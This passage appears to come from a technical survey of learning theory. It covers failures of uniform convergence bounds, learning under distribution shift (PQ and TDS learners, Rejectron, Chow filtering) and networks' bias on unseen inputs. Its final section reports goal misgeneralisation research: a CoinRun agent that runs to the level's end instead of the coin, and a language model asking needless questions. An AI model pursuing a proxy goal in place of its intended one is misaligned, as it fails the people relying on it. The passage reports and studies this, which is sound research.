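which is 28% for 10% noise. This holds even if the wrong labels follow a pattern. If the flips are independent of the inputs, a more careful argument gives the exact value of 18%. The network may have far more weights than there are examples, because random weights can switch off an unneeded neuron with a single number, and its other weights then do not matter.

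The theorem applies only to networks with at least 16 layers whose layers are wider than about m^(3/4). It also requires that inputs seldom repeat, since no rule can fit two different labels to the same input. The learner in the theorem does not use gradient descent, so the result describes most networks that fit the data, and gradient descent may still favour unusual ones.

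## A linear classifier that generalises although uniform convergence fails

The random-label experiment shows that a bound covering every rule a network could represent cannot explain why the network generalises. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that a bound can fail even if it covers only the rules that training produces on real data. Their simplest example is a single halfspace.

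### Signal and noise

Each input has a signal part x₁ with a few coordinates and a noise part x₂ with D coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of examples m. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so it determines the label. The noise coordinates are drawn independently of each other and of the label from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D.

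The learner predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and it takes one step of gradient descent for each example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After m examples

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = the sum of y·x₂ over the training examples.

The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are a record of the noise in the training set.

Let m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, and multiply the output by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct answer. The signal contributes 2mu·2u = 4 on every input. If the input was in the training set, its own noise vector is part of w₂ and contributes its squared length, about 32. The other noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, because independent random directions in a million dimensions almost always are, and together they contribute a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/D),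 or about 1.

| Input | Signal | Own noise | Other noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | ±1 | about 36 (right) |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 | ±1 | about 4 (right) |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28 (wrong) |

The rule fits all the training data. It mislabels a fresh example only if the random contribution falls below −4, so its error is about 0.004%.

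The VC dimension cannot explain this, because halfspaces over a million inputs can fit any labelling of 1,000 examples. Bounds based on the length of the weights and the margin also fail to explain it. The standard one is proportional to the length of the weights divided by the product of the margin and √m. Here the length grows like √m and the margin stays at about 36, so the bound does not shrink as m grows.

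### An equally likely data set that the rule gets wrong

The proof is based on the last row of the table. Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a new data set that is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Yet the learned rule, whose true error is 0.004%, misclassifies all 1,000 examples in the new set.

A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the gap between true error and training error in both directions. The limit must hold for every rule in the class and every sample, except for a set of exceptional samples with total probability at most δ. Nagarajan and Kolter made the class as small as possible by including only the rules that the learner outputs on the non-exceptional samples. One might hope to declare all the troublesome samples exceptional, but there are too many of them. Draw a training set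 S at random, and let S′ be its noise-reversed version. Four things could spoil the argument:

1. S is exceptional, which has probability at most δ.
2. S′ is exceptional, which also has probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
3. The rule learned from S has true error above ε, which has probability at most δ if D is large enough.
4. The rule gets some example in S′ right, which has probability at most 2δ/3.

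These probabilities add up to less than 1 when δ ≤ 1/4, so for some S none of the four events happens. For that S, the learned rule belongs to the class, S′ is not exceptional, and the gap between the rule's true error and its error on S′ is at least 1 − ε. Any valid two-sided bound is therefore nearly 100%, although every rule in the class may have error below ε.

Uniform convergence cannot fail like this for a cut-off on a line. The error regions of all typical learned cut-offs lie inside one short interval around the true cut-off, and a typical sample has few examples there, so all these cut-offs make few errors on the same sample. In the halfspace example each error region is just as improbable, but its location depends on the training set. The learned rule misclassifies the noise-reversed copy of every training example. Together, the error regions therefore cover practically the whole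 input space, and each typical sample lies entirely inside one of them. This is possible because there are so many noise directions that the learner can memorise each example's noise without disturbing its answers on fresh inputs.

This does not contradict the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution.

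The example also depends on limited data. The signal vector u shrinks as m grows, so each sample size has its own learning problem. If we fix u at the length chosen for 1,000 examples and add more data, the signal contributes 4m/1,000 while an example's own noise still contributes 32. Beyond 8,000 examples the signal is stronger, and the learned rule starts to classify the noise-reversed examples correctly, although there are still far more dimensions than examples. In another of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, the number of inputs D can be smaller than m. It needs to grow only like log m, because the hidden layer supplies the extra directions.

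### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter arrived at this example after measuring how published bounds for neural networks change with the training set size m. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on the MNIST digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). They calculated two bounds that depend on how far the weights have moved from their starting values and on how much each layer can stretch its input. Both quantities increased with m, and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, the test error falls by a factor of about 3.3 and the bounds rise by a factor of at least 6.6.

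Whether the bounds grow with the number of examples, m, depends on the network and the training settings. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as m^(−0.23), more slowly than the test error, which fell as m^(−0.44). With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds hardly changed. Simple bounds that count weights do shrink as 1/√m, but they start out enormous.

A second experiment tested for the noise-reversal effect in a trained network. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each was labelled by its sphere. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 rectified linear units was trained on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m. The researchers then moved each training point radially to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting data set is as likely to be drawn as the original, but the network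 misclassified every point in it, even after training on about 60,000 examples.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to the network's output bias, the constant it adds at the end. They analysed infinitely wide networks trained to output 1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer. Moving an input from radius r to radius r′ changes the output from f to

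(r′/r)·f + c(1 − r′/r),

where c depends on the output bias and the training data but not on the input. If c is small, the output keeps its sign, so the moved point gets its old label, which is now wrong. With radii 1 and 1.11, the network gets every moved point wrong if c is below 9.1 and every one right if c is above 10.1. A larger output bias or more examples raises c, and a large enough bias also removed the effect in ordinary networks of width 1,000.

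Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from data in which only the distance from the origin matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other data sets. This weakens the sphere experiment as evidence about networks in general but does not affect the proof for the halfspace.

### Applying the bound to a substitute rule

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned rule h and apply it to a substitute g that behaves similarly. The error of h splits into three parts:

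err(h) = [err(h) − err(g)] + [err(g) − training error of g] + training error of g.

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part.

One of their examples uses a Boolean threshold function. Suppose there are 41 inputs, an odd number to avoid ties, with every combination of on and off equally likely, and the true rule outputs yes when fewer than half are on. Switching every input to its opposite then reverses the label. The example's artificial learner labels everything correctly except the opposites of its training examples, which it gets wrong unless they were also in the training set. After 1,000 examples its error is at most about 5 in 10 billion, yet it almost certainly gets the whole set of opposites wrong, and that set was as likely to be drawn as the training set.

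The substitute discards the first k bits of every training input and fills them in at random each time it makes a prediction. It is then wrong on one of those opposites only if the random bits match the discarded ones, which happens with probability about 1/2^k. Its average true error equals the original learner's, because the refilled training set has the same distribution as a real one. With k = 20, the resulting bound on the original learner's average error is about 0.7%, and each further discarded bit roughly halves it.

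It is hard to find a suitable substitute for a real network. For the halfspace, one can set the noise weights to zero, though Nagarajan and Kolter had already objected that a bound for the simplified rule does not explain why the original works well. Bachmann and colleagues tried a natural simplification on the spheres, keeping only the dominant component of the network's function. The simplified network classified fresh data perfectly, but when trained on few examples it still got the moved points wrong.

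### Bounding only the harmful direction

On the noise-reversed data, a rule with low true error has high training error. A bound that guarantees low true error only has to exclude the opposite case, where a rule has low training error but high true error. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, and Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, raised this objection. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their proof covers only two-sided bounds, but argued that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, are two-sided in effect.

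Zhou and colleagues point out that no such argument can rule out one-sided bounds. If a learner nearly always outputs good rules, a bound only needs to cover the class of good rules, and no rule in that class has a true error far above its training error. But choosing this class requires already knowing which rules are good.

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that one-sided bounds also fail if the class has to be chosen without this knowledge. The halfspace example shows why. Suppose the signal might point along u or along −u, and the class must contain the learner's typical outputs in both cases. Reversing the signals, instead of the noise, in a training set from the first case gives a typical training set for the second. The rule learned from this new set has the same noise weights but reversed signal weights. On the original training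 set its total is −4 + 32 = 28, so it makes no mistakes. On fresh examples from the first case its total is about −4, so it is almost always wrong. The class therefore contains a rule with zero training error and a true error of nearly 100%.

The two rules have weight vectors of the same length and differ only in their margins on the original data, 36 against 28. Glasgow and colleagues proved that in a similar linear setting, every rule whose margin is close enough to the largest possible has low error, while a rule with half that margin may have high error. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer whose units raise the positive part of their input to a power h between 1 and 2. For ordinary rectified linear units, where h = 1, their analysis leaves no range in which large-margin networks generalise and uniform convergence fails.

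### Considering only rules that fit the data

The PAC proof for consistent learners needs to cover only rules that fit the sample. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to linear regression, where the labels are numbers with random noise of variance σ². The error is the average squared difference between prediction and label, so the lowest possible error is σ². A learner can fit the noisy labels exactly and its error can still approach σ². Researchers call this benign overfitting.

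Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a general version for Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits all m examples exactly has error at most about

B²T/m,

where T is the total variance of the inputs, leaving out a small number of strong directions. If the remaining variance is spread over far more than m directions, the shortest vector that fits the data has length at most about |w*| + σ√(m/T), where w* is the true weight vector. The second term is the extra length needed to memorise the noise. Substituting this for B gives

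(σ + |w*|√(T/m))²,

which approaches σ² if |w*|²T is small compared with m.

This does not help with the halfspace, because the rule with the reversed signal also fits every example and its weight vector is at most as long as the good rule's. It also does not contradict a stronger negative result by Bartlett and Long about the same shortest-vector learner for regression. They considered bounds on the excess error (the error minus the lowest possible error) that depend only on the learned rule, the number of examples m and δ, and that do not worsen too quickly with more data. If such a bound is valid for a broad set of distributions, it must sometimes stay above a constant while the true excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m.

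Their proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs never repeat, so the memorised noise is harmless. In the second, the number of possible inputs is only a few times m, so memorised inputs often come up again and the noise matters. The learned rule has the same distribution in both situations, so a bound that depends only on the rule cannot distinguish them and must be large in both. Koehler and colleagues reply that such bounds cannot use the fact that the training error is zero, whereas their own bound does.

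Research from 2026 has not settled whether uniform convergence can explain why practical networks generalise. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) interprets the negative results as evidence that no single classical mechanism accounts for all generalisation. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) list both negative and encouraging results and say that the question remains unclear after much investigation. They add that a positive answer would explain why test error stays close to training error, but not why the same networks can fit a new problem well.

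## Conjunction learners when the test data change

Every guarantee so far assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose the true rule is "x1", half of the training examples are positive, and x2 is off in one positive example in a thousand. Elimination deletes x2 only when it receives a positive example in which x2 is off, which has probability 0.0005 per draw. After 2,000 examples, x2 remains with probability 0.9995^2,000, or about 0.37. If the algorithm has deleted all the other irrelevant literals by then, it outputs "x1 and x2". This rule's error on the training distribution is 0.0005, a hundredth of the 0.05 that the standard setting allows.

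Now suppose half of the new inputs are positive, as before, but x2 is off in half of those. The rule is then wrong on 25% of the new data. The PAC guarantee still holds, because it concerns only the training distribution.

### How much the error can grow

Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, and suppose that the same true rule labels both. If no input is more than C times as likely under Q as under P, the error can grow at most C-fold, because

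err_Q(h) = the sum of Q(x) over the inputs that h mislabels ≤ C · err_P(h).

In the example, the probability of inputs with x1 on and x2 off rises from 0.0005 to 0.25, so C is 500 and the bound is 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25. The bound is exact here because the rule is wrong only on the inputs whose probability grew the most.

A learner that knows C in advance can aim for an error of ε/C, which takes C times as many examples. For conjunctions over 100 inputs and C = 500, the counting bound rises from 2,290 to about 1.1 million. In the example itself, about 9,200 training examples are enough for the learner to delete x2 with 99% probability. But if x2 were on in every positive example from the training distribution, C would be infinite and no amount of training data would help.

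Another bound adds a term instead of multiplying:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. In the example it is 0.2495, so this bound is also exactly 0.25. The bound is usually too pessimistic, as *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) notes, because it has to hold wherever the mistakes lie. If the change had affected only an input x3, and elimination had already deleted the literals of x3, the distance could be just as large, but the error would stay at 0.0005.

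Elimination's guarantee against wrong yeses covers every possible input, so any new mistakes after a change of distribution are wrong noes. The rule would still miss every positive input if x2 were off in all of them.

### Learning that may abstain

Elimination's positive predictions are always correct, so a cautious learner only has to decide which negative predictions to trust. An input is negative if no conjunction that fits the training data accepts it. To check this, the learner can run elimination again with the input added as a positive example. If the resulting rule accepts a training negative, then every conjunction that accepts the input and all the training positives does too, so the input must be negative. Otherwise the learner abstains.

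This learner never makes a mistake on any distribution, and in the example it abstains on exactly the inputs that elimination gets wrong. But it can abstain far too often. Suppose the true rule has 40 literals, and the training data are 1,000 random positives and 1,000 uniformly random strings. To confirm that a new random string is negative, the learner needs a training negative that satisfies every true literal the new string satisfies. Each training negative does so with probability (3/4)^40, or about one in 100,000, so with only about 1,000 of them the learner abstains on about 99% of random negative inputs.

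Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by tolerating a few errors and by showing the learner unlabelled examples from Q. The learner outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. In their definition, called PQ learning, the learner must achieve

Pr_Q[x is in S and h(x) is wrong] + Pr_P[x is not in S] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class. The limit on abstaining applies to the training distribution, because no learner can promise to answer often on data that may be entirely unfamiliar. On the new data, the learner abstains with probability at most ε + TV(P, Q).

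Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Find a rule h that fits the labelled training examples.
2. Look for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.
3. If there is one, abstain on every input where c and h disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such rule exists.

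In the example, h is "x1 and x2". The rule "x1" fits the same 2,000 examples and disagrees with h on a quarter of the new inputs, so Rejectron abstains on those. In general, Rejectron cannot stop while h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining new inputs, because the true rule would then be a suitable c. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

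This method needs a larger training set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each round can discard a part of the training distribution with probability of order d/m. Over 1/ε rounds the discarded probability adds up to d/(mε), so keeping it below ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes need this many. For conjunctions over 100 inputs, their theorem requires about 5.2 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to guarantee at most 10% error on the new data and at most 5% abstention on the training distribution.

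Computation is a more serious problem, because step 2 requires finding the rule with the fewest mistakes on arbitrary labels, which is NP-hard for conjunctions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker method is enough. For conjunctions, it has to find a rule that has almost no false positives and misses at most slightly more positives than the best conjunction with no false positives. They also proved that every efficient PQ learner gives such a method, so the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

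An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also let us learn DNF formulas efficiently, as an efficient agnostic learner would. Given examples labelled by a DNF formula with s conjunctions, we can use the negative examples as the PQ learner's training data and the positive ones, without labels, as the new inputs. Every conjunction in the formula outputs no on all the training data, so any of them could be the true rule, and one of them outputs yes on at least 1/s of the new inputs. The learner must therefore answer yes or abstain on nearly 1/s of the new inputs, while seldom doing so on the training data. Counting both "yes" and "abstain" as yes gives a rule that does slightly better than guessing, which is enough for boosting.

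In November 2026, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* proved that if the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF formulas, even when their conjunctions are very short. LWE is a problem about noisy linear equations, and much of modern cryptography relies on its hardness. Under the same assumption, no efficient PQ learner for conjunctions exists.

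Parities are easy to learn in this setting, although they are hard to learn from noisy labels. The learner answers only on inputs that are sums modulo 2 of training inputs. The training labels determine the labels of these inputs, so the learner's answers are always right.

### Accepting or refusing a whole data set

A simpler learner could inspect the new data and either vouch for its rule on all of them or refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call this TDS learning. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

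- Soundness: if it accepts, its rule has error at most ε on the new distribution.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

In the example, such a learner could refuse all the new data, although its rule is right on 75% of them. The definition makes no assumption about Q, but the efficient algorithms rely on a simple training distribution. For halfspaces over n inputs, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan obtained these running times:

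| Boundary | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the origin | Any isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the Gaussian | Some may be wrong | Polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| Anywhere | Gaussian | All correct | n^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Anywhere | Gaussian, or uniform on Boolean inputs | Some may be wrong | About n^O(1/ε²) |

If some labels are wrong, the error can be as high as a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of training error and error on the new data that any single halfspace achieves. No learner can avoid an error of order λ.

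When the labels are correct and the boundary passes through the origin, the learner first estimates the boundary's direction very accurately. Only inputs close to the estimated boundary then have uncertain labels, and the learner accepts if few of the new inputs lie there. This method fails when the boundary is so far from the origin that all the training labels are negative. The boundary could then lie in any direction, and a large share of ordinary inputs are on the positive side of some halfspace that fits the data. The learner instead labels every input negative and checks whether averages, over the new inputs, of products of at most about log(1/ε) coordinates match those of a Gaussian. If they do, few new inputs can lie far out in any one direction, so few can be positive.

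*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) achieved the stronger PQ guarantee for halfspaces in similar time, when the training inputs are Gaussian and the labels are correct.

Refusing a whole data set looks easier than judging each input, but without assumptions about the training distribution it is not. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner. Suppose a TDS learner accepts m inputs from P but refuses m inputs from Q. Replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time. At least one replacement must change the probability of acceptance by order 1/m, so the learner can be used to tell single inputs from P and Q apart slightly better than by guessing. A form of boosting amplifies this ability and divides the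 input space into three kinds of region:

- Where the TDS learner accepts, the final learner uses its rule.
- Where nearly all inputs come from Q, it abstains.
- Where nearly all inputs come from P, any answer will do, because few new inputs fall there.

Halfspaces therefore face the same barrier as conjunctions. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every training distribution would also learn DNF formulas. The same paper shows that the barrier disappears if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses during training.

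### Iterative Chow filtering

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended efficient PQ learning to many more classes for simple training distributions. Their guarantee separates the two kinds of failure. When all labels are correct, with probability at least 1 − δ the learner errs on at most a fraction ε of the new data and abstains on at most a fraction η of the training distribution. When labels may be wrong, the error is at most

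λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the two errors of the rule with the lowest total, and opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class.

The method works if every rule in the class lies between two polynomials of low degree ℓ whose average gap under P is small. It takes time of roughly n^O(ℓ). Conjunctions meet the condition when the Boolean inputs are uniform. The lower polynomial can be 0, and the upper one can be the product of any j of the conjunction's literals, which leaves an average gap of at most 1/2^j. The gap has to be of order εη, so log₂(1/(εη)) literals plus a constant are enough. The problem is therefore feasible for uniform training data, although for arbitrary training data it is as hard as learning DNF formulas.

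Earlier algorithms needed the average squared gap to be small. The new condition makes little difference for conjunctions, but for a DNF formula with s conjunctions it reduces the running time from about n^√s to n^O(log² s).

The learner first fits a rule f to the training data by L1 polynomial regression. It then filters the new inputs:

1. Search for a low-degree polynomial p for which the average of f(x)p(x) over the new inputs is much larger than the average of f(x)|p(x)| over the training inputs.
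2. If there is one, find a cut-off τ such that f(x)|p(x)| > τ is much more common among the new inputs than in training, and abstain on all inputs above it.
3. Do the same with 1 − f in place of f, and repeat until no such polynomial remains.

The name comes from Chow parameters, which are averages of a rule multiplied by a product of inputs. In the example, f is "x1 and x2", and the polynomial x1(1 − x2) equals 1 on exactly the inputs that f gets wrong. The average of (1 − f(x))·x1(1 − x2) is 0.0005 in training and 0.25 on the new data, so the filter removes these inputs. Each step removes a far larger share of the new data than of the training distribution P, so total abstention on P stays small.

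### What networks compute on unseen inputs

A neural network trained in the usual way produces an output for every input, so its inductive bias determines its output where it has no training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this bias on functions of 15 Boolean inputs. They left out every string that contained a certain pattern, trained networks on all the other strings, and examined which function each network computed over all inputs. Because the training data included every string outside the gap, a shortage of examples could not explain the networks' mistakes.

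With inputs written as 1 and −1, every function is a unique weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Many functions fit the training strings, and Abbe and colleagues define a lowest-degree one as having the smallest sum of squared weights on the highest-degree products, with ties broken by the same sum at the next highest degree, and so on.

In one experiment the target was the product x1x2, and the pair (−1, −1) never appeared in training. The function x1 + x2 − 1 agrees with the target on the other three pairs and has degree 1. A transformer with bidirectional attention learned almost exactly this function, and so did a random features model, which is a wide network that trains only its output weights. On the missing pair this function gives −3, while the correct value is 1. The researchers proved that training leads to the lowest-degree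 function that fits the training data, or close to it, for random features models with many inputs and suitable activations and for two simple kinds of linear network.

In the example, this preference leads to the right rule. Suppose that no training positive has x2 off, but x2 takes both values among the negatives. Every function of x1 and x2 that fits the data then has the form

x1 + a(1 + x1)(1 − x2)

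for some number a. The weight on the product x1x2 is −a, so the lowest-degree function has a = 0 and is simply x1. Elimination's answer, "x1 and x2", corresponds to a = −1/2. A network with this preference would get all the new data right, where elimination is wrong on 25%.

The training data would look the same if the true rule were "x1 and x2". Elimination would then be right, and the network would wrongly output yes on every input with x1 on and x2 off. If instead x1 and x2 were equal in every training example, the lowest-degree function would be (x1 + x2)/2, which is 0 and so gives no answer whenever they differ.

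The preference for the lowest-degree function is not universal. A standard network with four hidden layers learned a mixture of that function and the true one, and high learning rates could increase the true function's share. In a transformer that reads its input in one direction and has no position information, the outcome depended on the positions of the relevant bits. For the target x1x2, with one of the two bits always 1 in training, the true function's share was 55% in one arrangement and about zero in another. The preference can also weaken when a function uses nearly all the inputs.

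It also explains one failure on longer problems. If a network is trained on the parity of all 15 inputs using only strings with at most ten entries equal to −1, a polynomial of degree 10 fits all the training data. Abbe and colleagues prove that the lowest-degree function that fits the data has a mean squared error of more than a million, although the correct values are 1 and −1.

### Underspecification and goal misgeneralisation

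A learner that chose at random between "x1" and "x1 and x2" in the example would produce rules that ordinary testing can hardly distinguish. The second rule has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 fresh examples from the training distribution. On the new data, the first rule is perfect and the second is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in practical systems and called it underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image and language models several times, changing little more than the random seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed noticeably on data designed to probe a particular weakness, such as altered images.

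In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and an ambiguity in training can leave it pursuing the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin. This failure became much less common when the coin was elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels.

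Language models can fail in a similar way. Rohin Shah and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) gave a model worked examples that required it to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was.

Like x2, the end of the level accompanied the true condition in training, and nothing in the data separated the two. In both cases, the remedy is examples in which one occurs without the other. Elimination needs only one positive example with x2 off. The chance of receiving one is easy to calculate, but there is no such calculation for the CoinRun agent.

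Elimination and the agent fail in different ways. Elimination keeps x1 and adds x2 as an extra condition, so it can only be too cautious. The agent went for the end of the level instead of the coin, which fits "x2" alone. A conjunction is also easy to inspect, because elimination's output lists every literal that the data have not ruled out. A person can look for x2 in that list and test it, but the weights of a network contain no such list.
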